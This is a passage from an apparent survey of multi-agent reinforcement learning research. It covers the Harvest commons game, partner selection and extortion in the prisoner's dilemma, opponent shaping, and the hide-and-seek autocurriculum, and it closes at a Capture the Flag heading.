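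The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment in which Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and retrained the agents. Sustainability ended considerably lower than with the beam, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. If the agents had simply been learning to hold back, they could have done so without the beam.

The single-agent control supports the other half of the explanation. The lone agent on the small map improved steadily and came close to the best possible route. It could have ruined the map, since even one agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple there. However, the twelve agents shared a large map designed so that one agent can't strip it alone. The comparison therefore changes the map as well as the number of agents.

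### Territories, walls and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to occupy a small part of the map and drive the others out. It harvested this territory sustainably and earned more than the other eleven, who depleted most of the rest. So these learners can restrain themselves under the right conditions. The agent with the beam leaves apples to regrow because it will eat the regrowth itself, as would the owner in the calculation above. Perolat and colleagues point out that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and among human players of a similar laboratory game.

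They then gave the beam back to everyone and varied the walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, agents' returns were much less equal than on maps with several entrances or no walls. To see whether the inequality lasted, they tracked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. Where all the regions were equally rich, its lead eventually disappeared. Where one region had more closely packed apples, which regrow faster, the other agents never caught up. With several entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage.

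In these experiments, recovery can leave the group better off overall while one agent takes most of the gain. That agent's share depends on how easily it can guard a door.

### How the incentives changed during training

Perolat and colleagues used *Schelling diagrams*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to check what an agent would gain by changing its behaviour. They reduced the game to one choice per agent, between a policy that fires the beam and one that doesn't. Then they simulated groups with every possible mix of the two and plotted the average return of each policy against the number of agents that don't fire.

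At episode 500, well within the naive stage, an agent that switched from firing to not firing lowered every other agent's return, whether or not the others fired. So reducing the number of harvesters already helped the group, long before the agents had learned to do it.

By episode 3,000, firing had come to earn more than not firing whatever the others did, so the only Nash equilibrium was for all twelve agents to fire. The group as a whole did best when seven agents didn't fire and five did. When more than five agents were already not firing, each additional agent that didn't fire raised the returns of those that did and lowered the returns of the others that didn't, presumably because agents that don't fire are easy targets and don't shoot back.

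Only the policies had changed between the two points, so this is a concrete case of the moving-target problem. The change also created a new social dilemma in the mature stage, because each agent gains by firing but the group would do better with less of it. However, the diagrams compare only two types of policy, so the equilibrium they show may not be an equilibrium of the full game, where an agent could also learn to fire rarely or to guard a territory.

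### Weaknesses of the evidence

The agents' exploration rate fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, but Perolat and colleagues don't say how many episodes this took. This matters most for the naive stage. One of the eight actions is to fire, so an agent that acts at random fires on 12.5% of its steps. At an exploration rate of 0.1, random moves make it fire on only 1.25% of steps. Peace would therefore rise even if the agents learned nothing about the beam. Falling exploration also leaves more harvesters on the map and makes each of them follow its learned route more closely, and both changes make depletion more likely. The boundary at episode 900 may partly reflect when exploration got low enough, but no reported run uses a different schedule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

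The exploration schedule is a much weaker explanation for the recovery. Less exploration means fewer accidental shots, yet peace fell after episode 1,500, so the extra firing has to come from what the agents learned.

The final version of the paper also doesn't state how many runs the main figure averages or what its shading represents, although the published reviews include a request for both. Two of the three reviewers also asked for the code. One reviewer questioned the claim that the group does best with seven peaceful agents, because six looked higher on the plot, but Perolat and colleagues kept seven. The difference hardly affects the argument, since both numbers are far from the equilibrium of zero.

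Conflicting settings in the paper also make the experiment harder to repeat. The caption of the main figure gives a beam 10 squares long and 5 wide, while the appendix gives one 20 long and 5 wide. The longer beam covers twice the area and should make it easier to remove rivals, which the recovery depends on. The methods give an episode length of 1,000 steps, but the description of one recording gives 1,100.

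### What happened in later versions of Harvest

Researchers have since trained many self-interested agents in games of this type. The collapse, or at least a depleted map, is common, but the recovery is much rarer.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) is the closest match in learning algorithm. It trained ten independent deep Q-learners with a beam that temporarily removes its target. Over 10,000 episodes, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to roughly 50 and stayed low. Sustainability declined steadily from about 480 to 260. These figures are means over ten runs, so the result does not depend on a single seed. On average, the agents did not recover, although they had the beam that enabled the original group to do so and trained for more than twice as many episodes as the 2017 recordings cover.

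Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the fall and recovery with deep Q-learners, although they show only one run. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The PPO agents got stuck in the tragedy under all the settings tried, even with prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO learns only from what its current policy has just experienced, so once all the agents are greedy, they see only the results of greed. A deep Q-network also learns from a store of older experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse.

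That explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because Wu's deep Q-learners didn't recover either. Wu's agents saw only five squares in each direction, compared with up to 20 in the original game, and a shorter view might make it harder to keep rivals away. Nobody has yet isolated the cause by changing one of these features at a time.

Several other studies penalised targets instead of removing them. An agent that fires loses 1 reward and its target loses 50 but stays on the map, so conflict can't reduce the number of harvesters. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained two agents this way with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another policy-gradient method. The self-interested agents' joint return rose to a peak, dropped, and settled well below that peak. The result comes from one seed, but it is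 useful evidence about the first boundary because A2C agents draw their actions from the policy itself and have no exploration rate that falls on a schedule. The collapse therefore doesn't seem to need such a schedule, though its timing in the 2017 run may still have depended on one.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used seven PPO agents and the same fine, and found that self-interested agents did not learn restraint within 5 million steps (5,000 episodes). The table summarises how self-interested agents fared.

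| Study | Learners | Effect of a hit | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | deep Q-networks | removal for 25 steps | not stated | collapse, then recovery |
| Wu | deep Q-networks | temporary removal | 10 | decline, no recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | deep Q-networks | temporary removal | 1 | collapse, then recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | temporary removal | several settings | stuck in the tragedy |
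| Wei and colleagues | A2C | fine of 50 | 1 | decline, no recovery |
| Mohamed and colleagues | PPO | fine of 50 | 8 | no restraint |

The lack of recovery under fines fits the idea that recovery comes from removing harvesters, but this support is weak because the studies with fines also used different learning algorithms. In 2017 a reviewer asked for a direct comparison of removal and fines, which would still be informative.

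### What it takes to produce restraint

In the later studies, some groups do preserve their apples, but their agents learn from something other than their own harvest. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward sharing this requires in *SocialJax*, a collection of fast social-dilemma environments. On their open Harvest map, PPO agents rewarded only for their own apples ended with a mean return of 67 and fewer than one apple left. Agents that each received the group's total reward reached 420 and left about 24 apples.

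Guo and colleagues also rewarded agents for a mixture of their own apples and other agents' apples. When another agent's apple counted a quarter as much as an agent's own, the return was 70, hardly better than with pure self-interest. When it counted half as much, the return was 283. On a map with two walled rooms, a weight of one quarter was enough to raise the return from 71 to 191. These jumps come from changing the weight, so they aren't evidence of a stage in learning.

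Their Schelling diagrams compare restrained harvesters with greedy ones, whereas the 2017 diagrams compared shooters with non-shooters. On the open map, a single greedy agent badly hurts everyone, since it eats the last apple in patch after patch. An agent does better by being restrained if all the others are restrained, but by being greedy if some of them are greedy. So if these were the only two policies, a group that reached universal restraint would stay there. Reaching it is hard, because a group of agents that start with random behaviour and improve at different speeds will almost always include a greedy one.

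Other ways of changing the reward also work. Wei and colleagues gave each agent a stake in its partner's future return, and with a large enough stake the drop disappeared. The joint return rose slowly to about the selfish agents' peak and stayed there. Caftory and colleagues scored whole episodes by a social measure such as efficiency and trained a network to predict rewards that agreed with those scores. Agents that learned from the predicted rewards escaped the tragedy of the commons. In one version of the method, the network learned to predict a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with other apples nearby.

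Wu's agents rated one another. An agent's reputation fell if another saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, and rose if it stood next to such an apple and left it. With this system, returns rose above 110, more than double the level without it. But each agent also received its reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as extra reward at every step. Over 1,000 steps, a perfect reputation adds 1,000 to an agent's reward, far more than the apples do. The experiment shows that agents will learn restraint if the reward for it is large enough, but not that self-interested agents will discover it by trial and error.

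### Does "maturity" deserve to be called cooperation?

Caftory and colleagues say that agents in the mature stage adopt more sustainable strategies, balancing immediate reward against preserving the commons. Wu attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The original evidence supports Wu's reading: peace falls as the harvest recovers, disabling the beam leads to much more depletion, and by episode 3,000 every agent does better by firing than by holding its fire. Cooperation in a social dilemma would require an agent to give up some reward, whereas firing the beam benefits the shooter and helps the group only as a side effect.

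The recovery is also modest, since after thousands of episodes the agents collected only slightly more than they had when they moved at random. The sixfold difference between 67 and 420 comes from another map and another algorithm, but it suggests that a group of skilled harvesters with aligned rewards can far exceed its starting level.

A high group return does not mean that every agent benefits. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with access to one another's rewards produced the most apples in their version of Harvest, but almost all of the additional apples went to a single agent. A milder form of this inequality had already appeared on the walled maps of 2017.

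The mature agents might still be cooperating if they learned some restraint alongside the shooting, as the lone agent with a beam did inside its territory. The control without a beam doesn't rule this out, because those agents trained without one from the start. A better test would be to freeze the mature agents' policies, switch off the beam and measure how long the apples last. If the apples ran out by step 500 again, the agents would have learned nothing about sparing them. If the apples lasted, the agents would have learned some restraint, though they might be protecting their own future supply rather than considering the others.

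## From defection to reciprocal cooperation

The orchard agents restored their apple supply by shooting one another, so they are poor evidence about how selfish learners come to cooperate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence because cooperating is a single action that researchers can count. Independent Q-learners often end up defecting in this game, but in some experiments agents with purely selfish rewards first defect, then exploit one another, and only then cooperate.

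### Choosing whom to play

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let 20 Q-learners choose their partners. In each round, every agent picks another agent, which cannot refuse, and the two play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. When choosing, agents see every candidate's last action, and the choice itself earns no reward.

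Each agent has one network for choosing partners and another for playing. The playing network receives only the partner's last action, so it can represent just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and a reversed tit-for-tat that does the opposite of what the partner last did. Anastassacos and colleagues could therefore count strategies as well as outcomes. Their tit-for-tat differs slightly from the usual one because the partner's last action may have been against another agent, so an agent that defects against one partner can be observed to have done so by the next.

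The first stage lasts until about episode 2,500, and mutual defection rises throughout. The agents have not yet learned to choose partners, so an agent's record has little effect on who picks it. Defecting then earns a reward exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The group's return falls because two agents acting at random average 4 between them, while two defectors get 2.

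Meanwhile, the choosing networks learn to pick partners that cooperate, because a defecting agent earns 4 from a cooperator and only 1 from another defector. In the second stage, agents choose well enough that exploitation rises and mutual defection drops steeply, although most of them still defect. An exploiter and its victim earn 4 between them, the same as two random players, so the group's return could recover fully without any agent becoming more cooperative.

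A record of cooperation also becomes valuable in this stage, because agents that have cooperated get many more games. No payoff in this version of the dilemma is negative, so an extra game never lowers an agent's total. The benefit is small at first. At episode 2,500, the popular cooperators earned about as much as everyone else, because most agents that picked them did so to exploit them. But a popular agent earns 3 whenever its partner also cooperates, and exploration makes this happen often enough for some agents to learn from it.

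At about episode 5,000, exploitation begins to fall steeply as agents learn to defect against partners with a bad record. Doing so earns them 1 instead of 0 and reduces what exploiters earn. Suppose a share q of the agents with good records play tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate. A habitual defector that picks partners from this group earns 1 from each retaliator and 4 from each unconditional cooperator, or 4 − 3q on average. A habitual cooperator earns 3 from both. Defection therefore earns less than cooperation once q exceeds one third, even without counting the games a defector misses because few agents pick it.

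Mutual cooperation climbs steadily from about episode 7,500 and is the most common outcome by episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the partners that agents choose have cooperated in their previous game. The fourth stage begins at about episode 15,000. Most games now end in mutual cooperation, and both the use of tit-for-tat and the group's return are at their highest.

Rewards were most unequal during the third stage. A tit-for-tat player that punishes a defector then has a defection on its own record, so fewer agents pick it in the next round. Agents that always cooperate avoid this but still benefit from the punishment, and on average they earned the most. Tit-for-tat spread anyway, probably because each agent learns by comparing its own two actions in the situation it faces, not by copying the agent with the highest reward. Against a partner that is about to defect, defecting is the better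 action.

When the control experiment paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never adopted a cooperative strategy, so the stages depend on partner choice. Exploration stayed fixed at 5% for playing and 10% for choosing partners, so an exploration schedule can't explain the stages, though it might explain the orchard's first boundary. The published outcome curves average 14 runs, so a transition may be sharper in a single run than in the mean.

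When Anastassacos and colleagues raised the exploration rate, the group went through the stages faster but ended up less cooperative. With a lower rate, the group did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Random actions help a lone cooperator among defectors because its partners sometimes cooperate by accident. In a cooperative group, random actions lead to accidental defections, which reduce the victim's reward by 3 and damage the record of the agent that defected.

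### Why differences between agents matter

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) explains mathematically how partner choice can make cooperation worthwhile. Its model is a large population in which each agent has its own probability x of cooperating, whoever it faces, and learns by policy gradient. Each player gets b if both cooperate and c if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b + c and the other player gets 0. The payoffs in the previous experiment fit this pattern, with b = 3 and c = 1.

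Under a rule called *Out-for-Tat*, two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random. In an episode of two rounds, the gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

gain = b · Var(x) − 2c

where Var(x) is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Cooperating costs c in each round. In return, the agent may keep a partner that has just cooperated, and such a partner is better than a random one only if some agents cooperate more than others. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating simply loses 2c. If half the agents always cooperate and the other half never do, the variance is 1/4, the largest possible, and the gain is b/4 − 2c.

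By this formula, cooperation can grow in two-round episodes only if b is more than eight times c, though Russell and colleagues state a looser minimum of four times. Longer episodes lower the required ratio because a good partnership can last longer. With random partners, or with partners that stay together whatever they do, cooperating brings no compensating benefit, and the average dynamics provably lead to pure defection. Cooperation fails in fixed partnerships because the agents cannot respond to what their partners did.

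A population that has learned to defect has very little variance, so it is unlikely to start cooperating. Chance has to create some differences first, and a higher learning rate makes that easier. Even then, in simulations of Out-for-Tat with 1,000 agents, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors.

### Influencing a partner that learns

In another line of research, *opponent shaping*, agents take account of how their actions affect what others learn. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent works out how its partner's parameters would change in the next learning step, then adjusts its own policy to do well against the changed partner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers had watched independent learners defect continuously, and were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered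 tit-for-tat. In 2022 Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, which needs no explicit model of the partner and treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, which adds a single term to an ordinary policy-gradient update. The term favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse.

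At first it was unclear why such agents cooperate, since each influences the other for its own benefit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation based on *extortion*, in which an agent's policy makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward.

In their version of the dilemma, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose agent A cooperates in three quarters of rounds as long as agent B always cooperates, and always defects if B does not. By cooperating, B earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 per round, which is more than the 0 it would get by defecting. Agent A earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. If B learns from its own rewards without knowing A's plan, it will tend to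 cooperate and accept the smaller share.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents, which can observe a partner's learning, discovered extortion even when they started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned to extort simple learners then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each was under pressure to give in. Groups that mixed simple and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. The results come from 32 seeds and use exact expected returns, so noisy estimates did not affect them.

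The explanation also accounts for why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead: each was trying to extort the other. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new simple learner against one of the policies that looked many steps ahead, and the policy successfully extorted the learner.

### Working out the partner during play

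Opponent shaping requires either a model of how the partner learns or a division of the group into fast, simple learners and slow, far-sighted ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without either. Their agents are recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the episode so far. An agent's weights stay fixed during each 100-round episode, but its behaviour can change as it sees more of its partner, which is called *in-context learning*. Each agent therefore learns quickly within an episode and slowly across episodes, as training updates its weights.

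During training, an agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed policy. Five random numbers set each fixed partner's chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents are not told who their partner is and have to work it out from how the partner plays.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is the policy-gradient method also used in the orchard studies. *Predictive policy improvement* (PPI) trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the policy towards actions that did well in the simulation. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. The results cover ten seeds.

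They then tested each step in the proposed causal chain separately. First, they trained a PPI agent only against a variety of fixed partners. This training produced an agent that adapted to its partner within an episode and approached the best response.

Weis and colleagues next froze this agent's weights and trained a new PPI agent against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than its partner earned but less than the 1 that each agent gets from mutual cooperation. In the same experiment with A2C, the exploiter earned about 1.25. However, the A2C agent played irregularly, and the researchers suspect that it had found a complex adversarial strategy against that particular opponent, so its result is weaker evidence of ordinary extortion than the PPI result.

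Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Within an episode, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, and the weight updates then strengthened this tendency. PPI pairs became steadily more cooperative. A2C pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, tested whether cooperation in the full setup depends on agents having to infer their partner's policy. In one, agents received their partner's identity at the start of each episode, either as a fixed partner's five numbers or as a signal that the partner was another learner. In the other, there were no fixed partners. Both ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents with no need to infer their partner's policy don't learn to adapt, and that an agent that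 doesn't adapt can't be pushed into cooperating. For PPI, the second ablation is weaker evidence because it also replaced the initial training data, which came from games between fixed partners, with random actions.

### When the sequence stalls

Both routes to cooperation depend on what agents can find out about one another and on how often they meet. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, varied both. In their first set of experiments, they placed 32 deep Q-learners on a network, where each played against neighbours assigned at random.

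Dense networks were bad for cooperation. In random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it benefits less from cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. Son and colleagues compare this to lowering the discount factor γ. With their payoffs, constant cooperation stops being the best reply to tit-for-tat when γ falls below 0.2.

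Besides the number of neighbours, the arrangement of links also affects defection. In another type of network, Son and colleagues kept the number of links constant and rewired some of them at random, which shortens the average path between two agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and it exceeded 90% in some networks with average paths shorter than 3. They suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. But rewiring also breaks up tight groups of neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

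They then let the agents choose partners from the whole population, as in the 2019 experiment, and varied how much each agent knew about the others. They ran 20 seeds of each combination for 200,000 rounds.

| Past actions visible | Identity hidden | Identity shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperation spreads within about 50,000 rounds and lasts | mutual cooperation rises to 40% of games, then falls below 30% |
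| 5 or 10 | early cooperation, then exploitation, then defection, then cooperation again | a similar sequence, ending above 50% mutual cooperation |

Cooperation emerged more slowly or less often when agents could see more of each other's past actions. An agent that sees only one past action can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator that has just cooperated, so picking victims is risky. A longer record helps exploiters because retaliators, unlike unconditional cooperators, usually have some defections in their history. Exploiters can then move from one easy victim to the next, and lasting cooperation doesn't develop until most of the victims have learned to retaliate.

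When agents can see each other's identities, a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. This takes longer than what a defector that few others pick has to learn, which is only how to treat the partner it has chosen. Longer records reduce the cooperator's disadvantage because agents then rely more on a partner's behaviour than on its identity. Weis and colleagues also saw cooperation fail when agents knew whom they faced. In both experiments, agents could tell partners apart, so they learned separate responses instead of a single general rule that would have supported cooperation.

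Reputation summarises more of an agent's past than a single action does. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents assess one another partly from their own dealings and partly from gossip. Groups of ten played a donation game, in which one agent can give up some of its own reward to benefit another. They cooperated less when either source of information was removed. The full method also did better than LOLA.

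Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, studied how reputation interacts with the temptation to defect. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays against its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + b and the cooperator gets −b. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. The better the average reputation around an agent, the more its neighbours' payoffs count in the reward it learns from.

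When b was small, cooperation stayed near 50% for about 10,000 steps and then rose directly. Near a critical value of b, cooperation fell almost to zero and stayed there for roughly 100,000 steps, then recovered as surviving clusters of cooperators grew and took over. At b = 0.47, runs with identical settings ended differently, some with about 80% cooperation and others with none. At higher values of b, defection was permanent.

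An approximation in the same paper helps to explain the difference. Cooperating raises an agent's learning reward once the average reputation r of its neighbours satisfies

r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

Reputations start at random and average 0.5. At b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.48, so cooperation is favoured in an average neighbourhood from the beginning. At b = 1/3, the threshold equals the average reputation. At b = 0.47, it is 0.56, so cooperation has to start in neighbourhoods where reputations happen to be above average. These agents are not strictly selfish. In a neighbourhood with perfect reputations, an agent learns entirely from its neighbours' payoffs, so the model provides weaker evidence about self-interested learners than the partner-selection experiments do.

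### Is exploitation a necessary step?

The later experiments show that exploitation isn't always necessary for cooperation, contrary to what two accounts imply. Anastassacos and colleagues suggest that agents go through the four stages *in order to* reach cooperation, and Weis and colleagues attribute cooperation to mutual extortion.

Son and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample to the idea that the stages are prerequisites that must occur in a fixed order. When their agents chose partners by a single past action and did not know identities, cooperation rose without an exploitative stage. With longer records, the agents went through cooperation, exploitation and defection before reaching lasting cooperation. Son and colleagues describe this sequence as similar to the one reported in 2019, but there exploitation came after defection, not before it.

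The 2019 agents went through exploitation even though they too saw only one past action, possibly because their choosing networks received the candidates' records in a fixed order. Those networks could therefore learn which agents were easy to exploit, even though the playing networks did not know whom they faced. A second difference is that Son and colleagues shifted the payoffs so that cooperative and defecting strategies would be equally common at the start. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these two differences.

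*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that learners can go from defection to cooperation without any exploitation. The two players share one Q-table and remember both players' last actions. They start by always defecting and end with a policy called *Pavlov*, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

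The proof needs optimistic starting values, which overestimate what some actions are worth. For example, let the payoffs again be 3, 0, 4 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.6 and no exploration. After mutual defection, the table's starting values are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 6.5 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. Constant mutual defection is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the estimate of 5 falls as the players keep defecting. Once it drops below 4, both players switch to cooperating after a round of mutual defection.

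The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Under this alternation, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth about 4.4, so the estimate of 6.5 falls too. Once it drops below 6, the players start cooperating after mutual cooperation. From then on they cooperate in every round. Constant cooperation is worth 7.5, so the estimate for cooperating rises and the policy stops changing. The players go through three distinct stages, and neither ever earns more than the other.

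This proof is limited because the two players share a table. Without exploration, they always act alike, so neither could exploit the other even if that were profitable. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to small amounts of exploration, but they name self-play as its main limitation. The proof shows that lower-than-expected rewards from defection can be enough to start cooperation, though separate learners may need something more.

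The experiments of Weis and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an exploitative step is necessary, because agents defected every time in ablations that removed the need to infer what kind of partner they had. But those ablations removed more than the opportunity for extortion. Some of the random fixed partners reciprocate cooperation, and an agent that can't tell such a partner from another learner has a reason to treat both the same way. Two learners could then begin to cooperate because each mistakes the other for a reciprocating fixed partner. In snapshots from early in training, agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more later on, which supports the extortion account. But these agents also trained with varied partners, so the snapshots don't show that cooperation would have failed without extortion.

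In the partner-selection game, exploitation seems to matter mainly because it teaches agents to retaliate. One could test this by making more than a third of the agents with good records play tit-for-tat from the beginning. Habitual defection would then earn less than cooperation as soon as agents learned to choose partners. If the population went straight from defection to cooperation, that would show that it needs retaliators to cooperate, and that exploitation is only one way to produce them.

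## Strategy and counter-strategy in team games

In the partner-selection game, agents learned to retaliate because other agents had learned to exploit them. Games between opposing teams produce such responses more regularly, because one team's gain is the other's loss. When the attackers learn a new skill, the defenders' task becomes harder even though the rules have not changed. If the defenders learn to counter it, the attackers' task becomes harder in turn. Researchers call this sequence an *autocurriculum*, a curriculum that agents generate by competing. The best-documented examples date from 2018 and 2019.

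Many of these experiments use *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the opponent starts weak and improves along with the learner, so the training examples run from easy to hard. The book attributes the speed of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned in days using only self-play, to this ordering. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which also learned from a database of games, took weeks or months.

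### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can drag boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. At each later step, every hider gets 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. An agent's total reward for an episode therefore lies between −144 and 144, before any penalty for leaving the arena. Agents earn nothing for touching an object.

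Baker and colleagues used PPO, the policy-gradient method that got stuck in the tragedy of the orchard, to train one network shared by all agents. When the agents had separate networks, they also went through all six stages but needed more experience.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes | Change in the object counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | hiders flee and seekers pursue | from the start | – |
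| Fort building | hiders lock boxes together or against walls | about 25 million | more boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | seekers climb ramps into the forts | about 100 million | more ramp movement after preparation |
| Ramp defence | hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | about 110 million | ramps locked during preparation |
| Box surfing | seekers ride on boxes to the forts | about 380 million | slightly more box movement after preparation |
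| Surf defence | hiders lock all the boxes before building | not stated | more boxes locked during preparation |

Each new behaviour increases a team's reward only because of an earlier one. A ramp is useless to a seeker while the hiders are in the open, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers use them.

The seekers took 75 million episodes to learn to get over the forts, but the hiders needed only 10 million to respond. Ramp use is probably hard to discover by chance because a seeker has to drag a ramp to a wall, climb it and jump in before it earns any extra reward. The hiders had already learned to drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same with ramps.

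The timings are approximate. Baker and colleagues ran three seeds and plotted each one, but their text gives only one set of episode counts. In a separate test of training scale, their standard model took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. They don't explain why this differs from the 110 million implied by their main account. The scale test may have used other runs, or a stricter criterion for when the stage was reached.

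The object counts support most of the boundaries between stages, but box surfing shows up only as a slight increase in box movement. The counts record the distance an object moved but not the direction, so dragging a ramp to a fort looks the same as dragging it away. Separate counts for the preparation period help with this, because only the hiders can move objects then.

A variant of the game provides a more independent check. Hiders could earn extra reward by eating food, but only while the whole team was hidden. The amount they ate fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built forts, levelled off when the seekers began using ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against the ramps.

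Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and were surprised when two more followed. Box surfing relies on a quirk in the simulation that lets an agent move itself, and any box it is holding, even when it is not touching the ground. A seeker therefore brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box and rides it to the fort. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, says they had not known their environment supported some of the strategies. The researchers doubt that the current game will produce more than six stages.

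### Why a new skill may not raise reward

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against box surfing. Baker and colleagues suggest that teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. Larger teams divide the work. Pairs locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

Reward can also fall when a new skill works well, because the opponents are improving too. Suppose hiders stay out of sight in 60% of steps, for an average reward of 0.2 per step. The seekers then get better at surfing, which alone would reduce the share to 40%. Over the same period, the hiders learn to lock boxes, which raises the share by 10 percentage points. They are now hidden in half of the steps, and their average reward has fallen to 0. Without the new skill, it would have been −0.2.

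A researcher could measure how much the skill helps by testing the old and new hiders against the same frozen seekers. Rating systems such as Elo, which estimate skill from match results, allow similar comparisons across many opponents. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a rising rating doesn't show whether agents have found a new strategy or become better at an old one.

### What the six stages depend on

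Batch size strongly affected the agents' progress. The standard model learned from batches of 64,000 short sequences of play. Halving the batch size made training slower but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. OpenAI reports that with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes, so longer training might have been enough.

The researchers also varied how much the arena changed from one episode to the next. Each row below is a separate training setup, so the table shows how the agents' behaviour depended on the setup.

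| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | 2 |

The agents reached all six stages in every setup with random walls, even with one player per team and a fixed set of boxes. Removing the walls cut the number to four, and removing both the walls and the teammates cut it to two. In those last setups, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Walls may matter partly because a hider can use one as a side of its fort. A lone hider without walls has to build the whole fort from boxes in 96 steps.

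The available objects also affect which counter-strategy emerges. In a simpler arena with a single room, agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders responded to ramp use by pulling the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

### Capture the Flag

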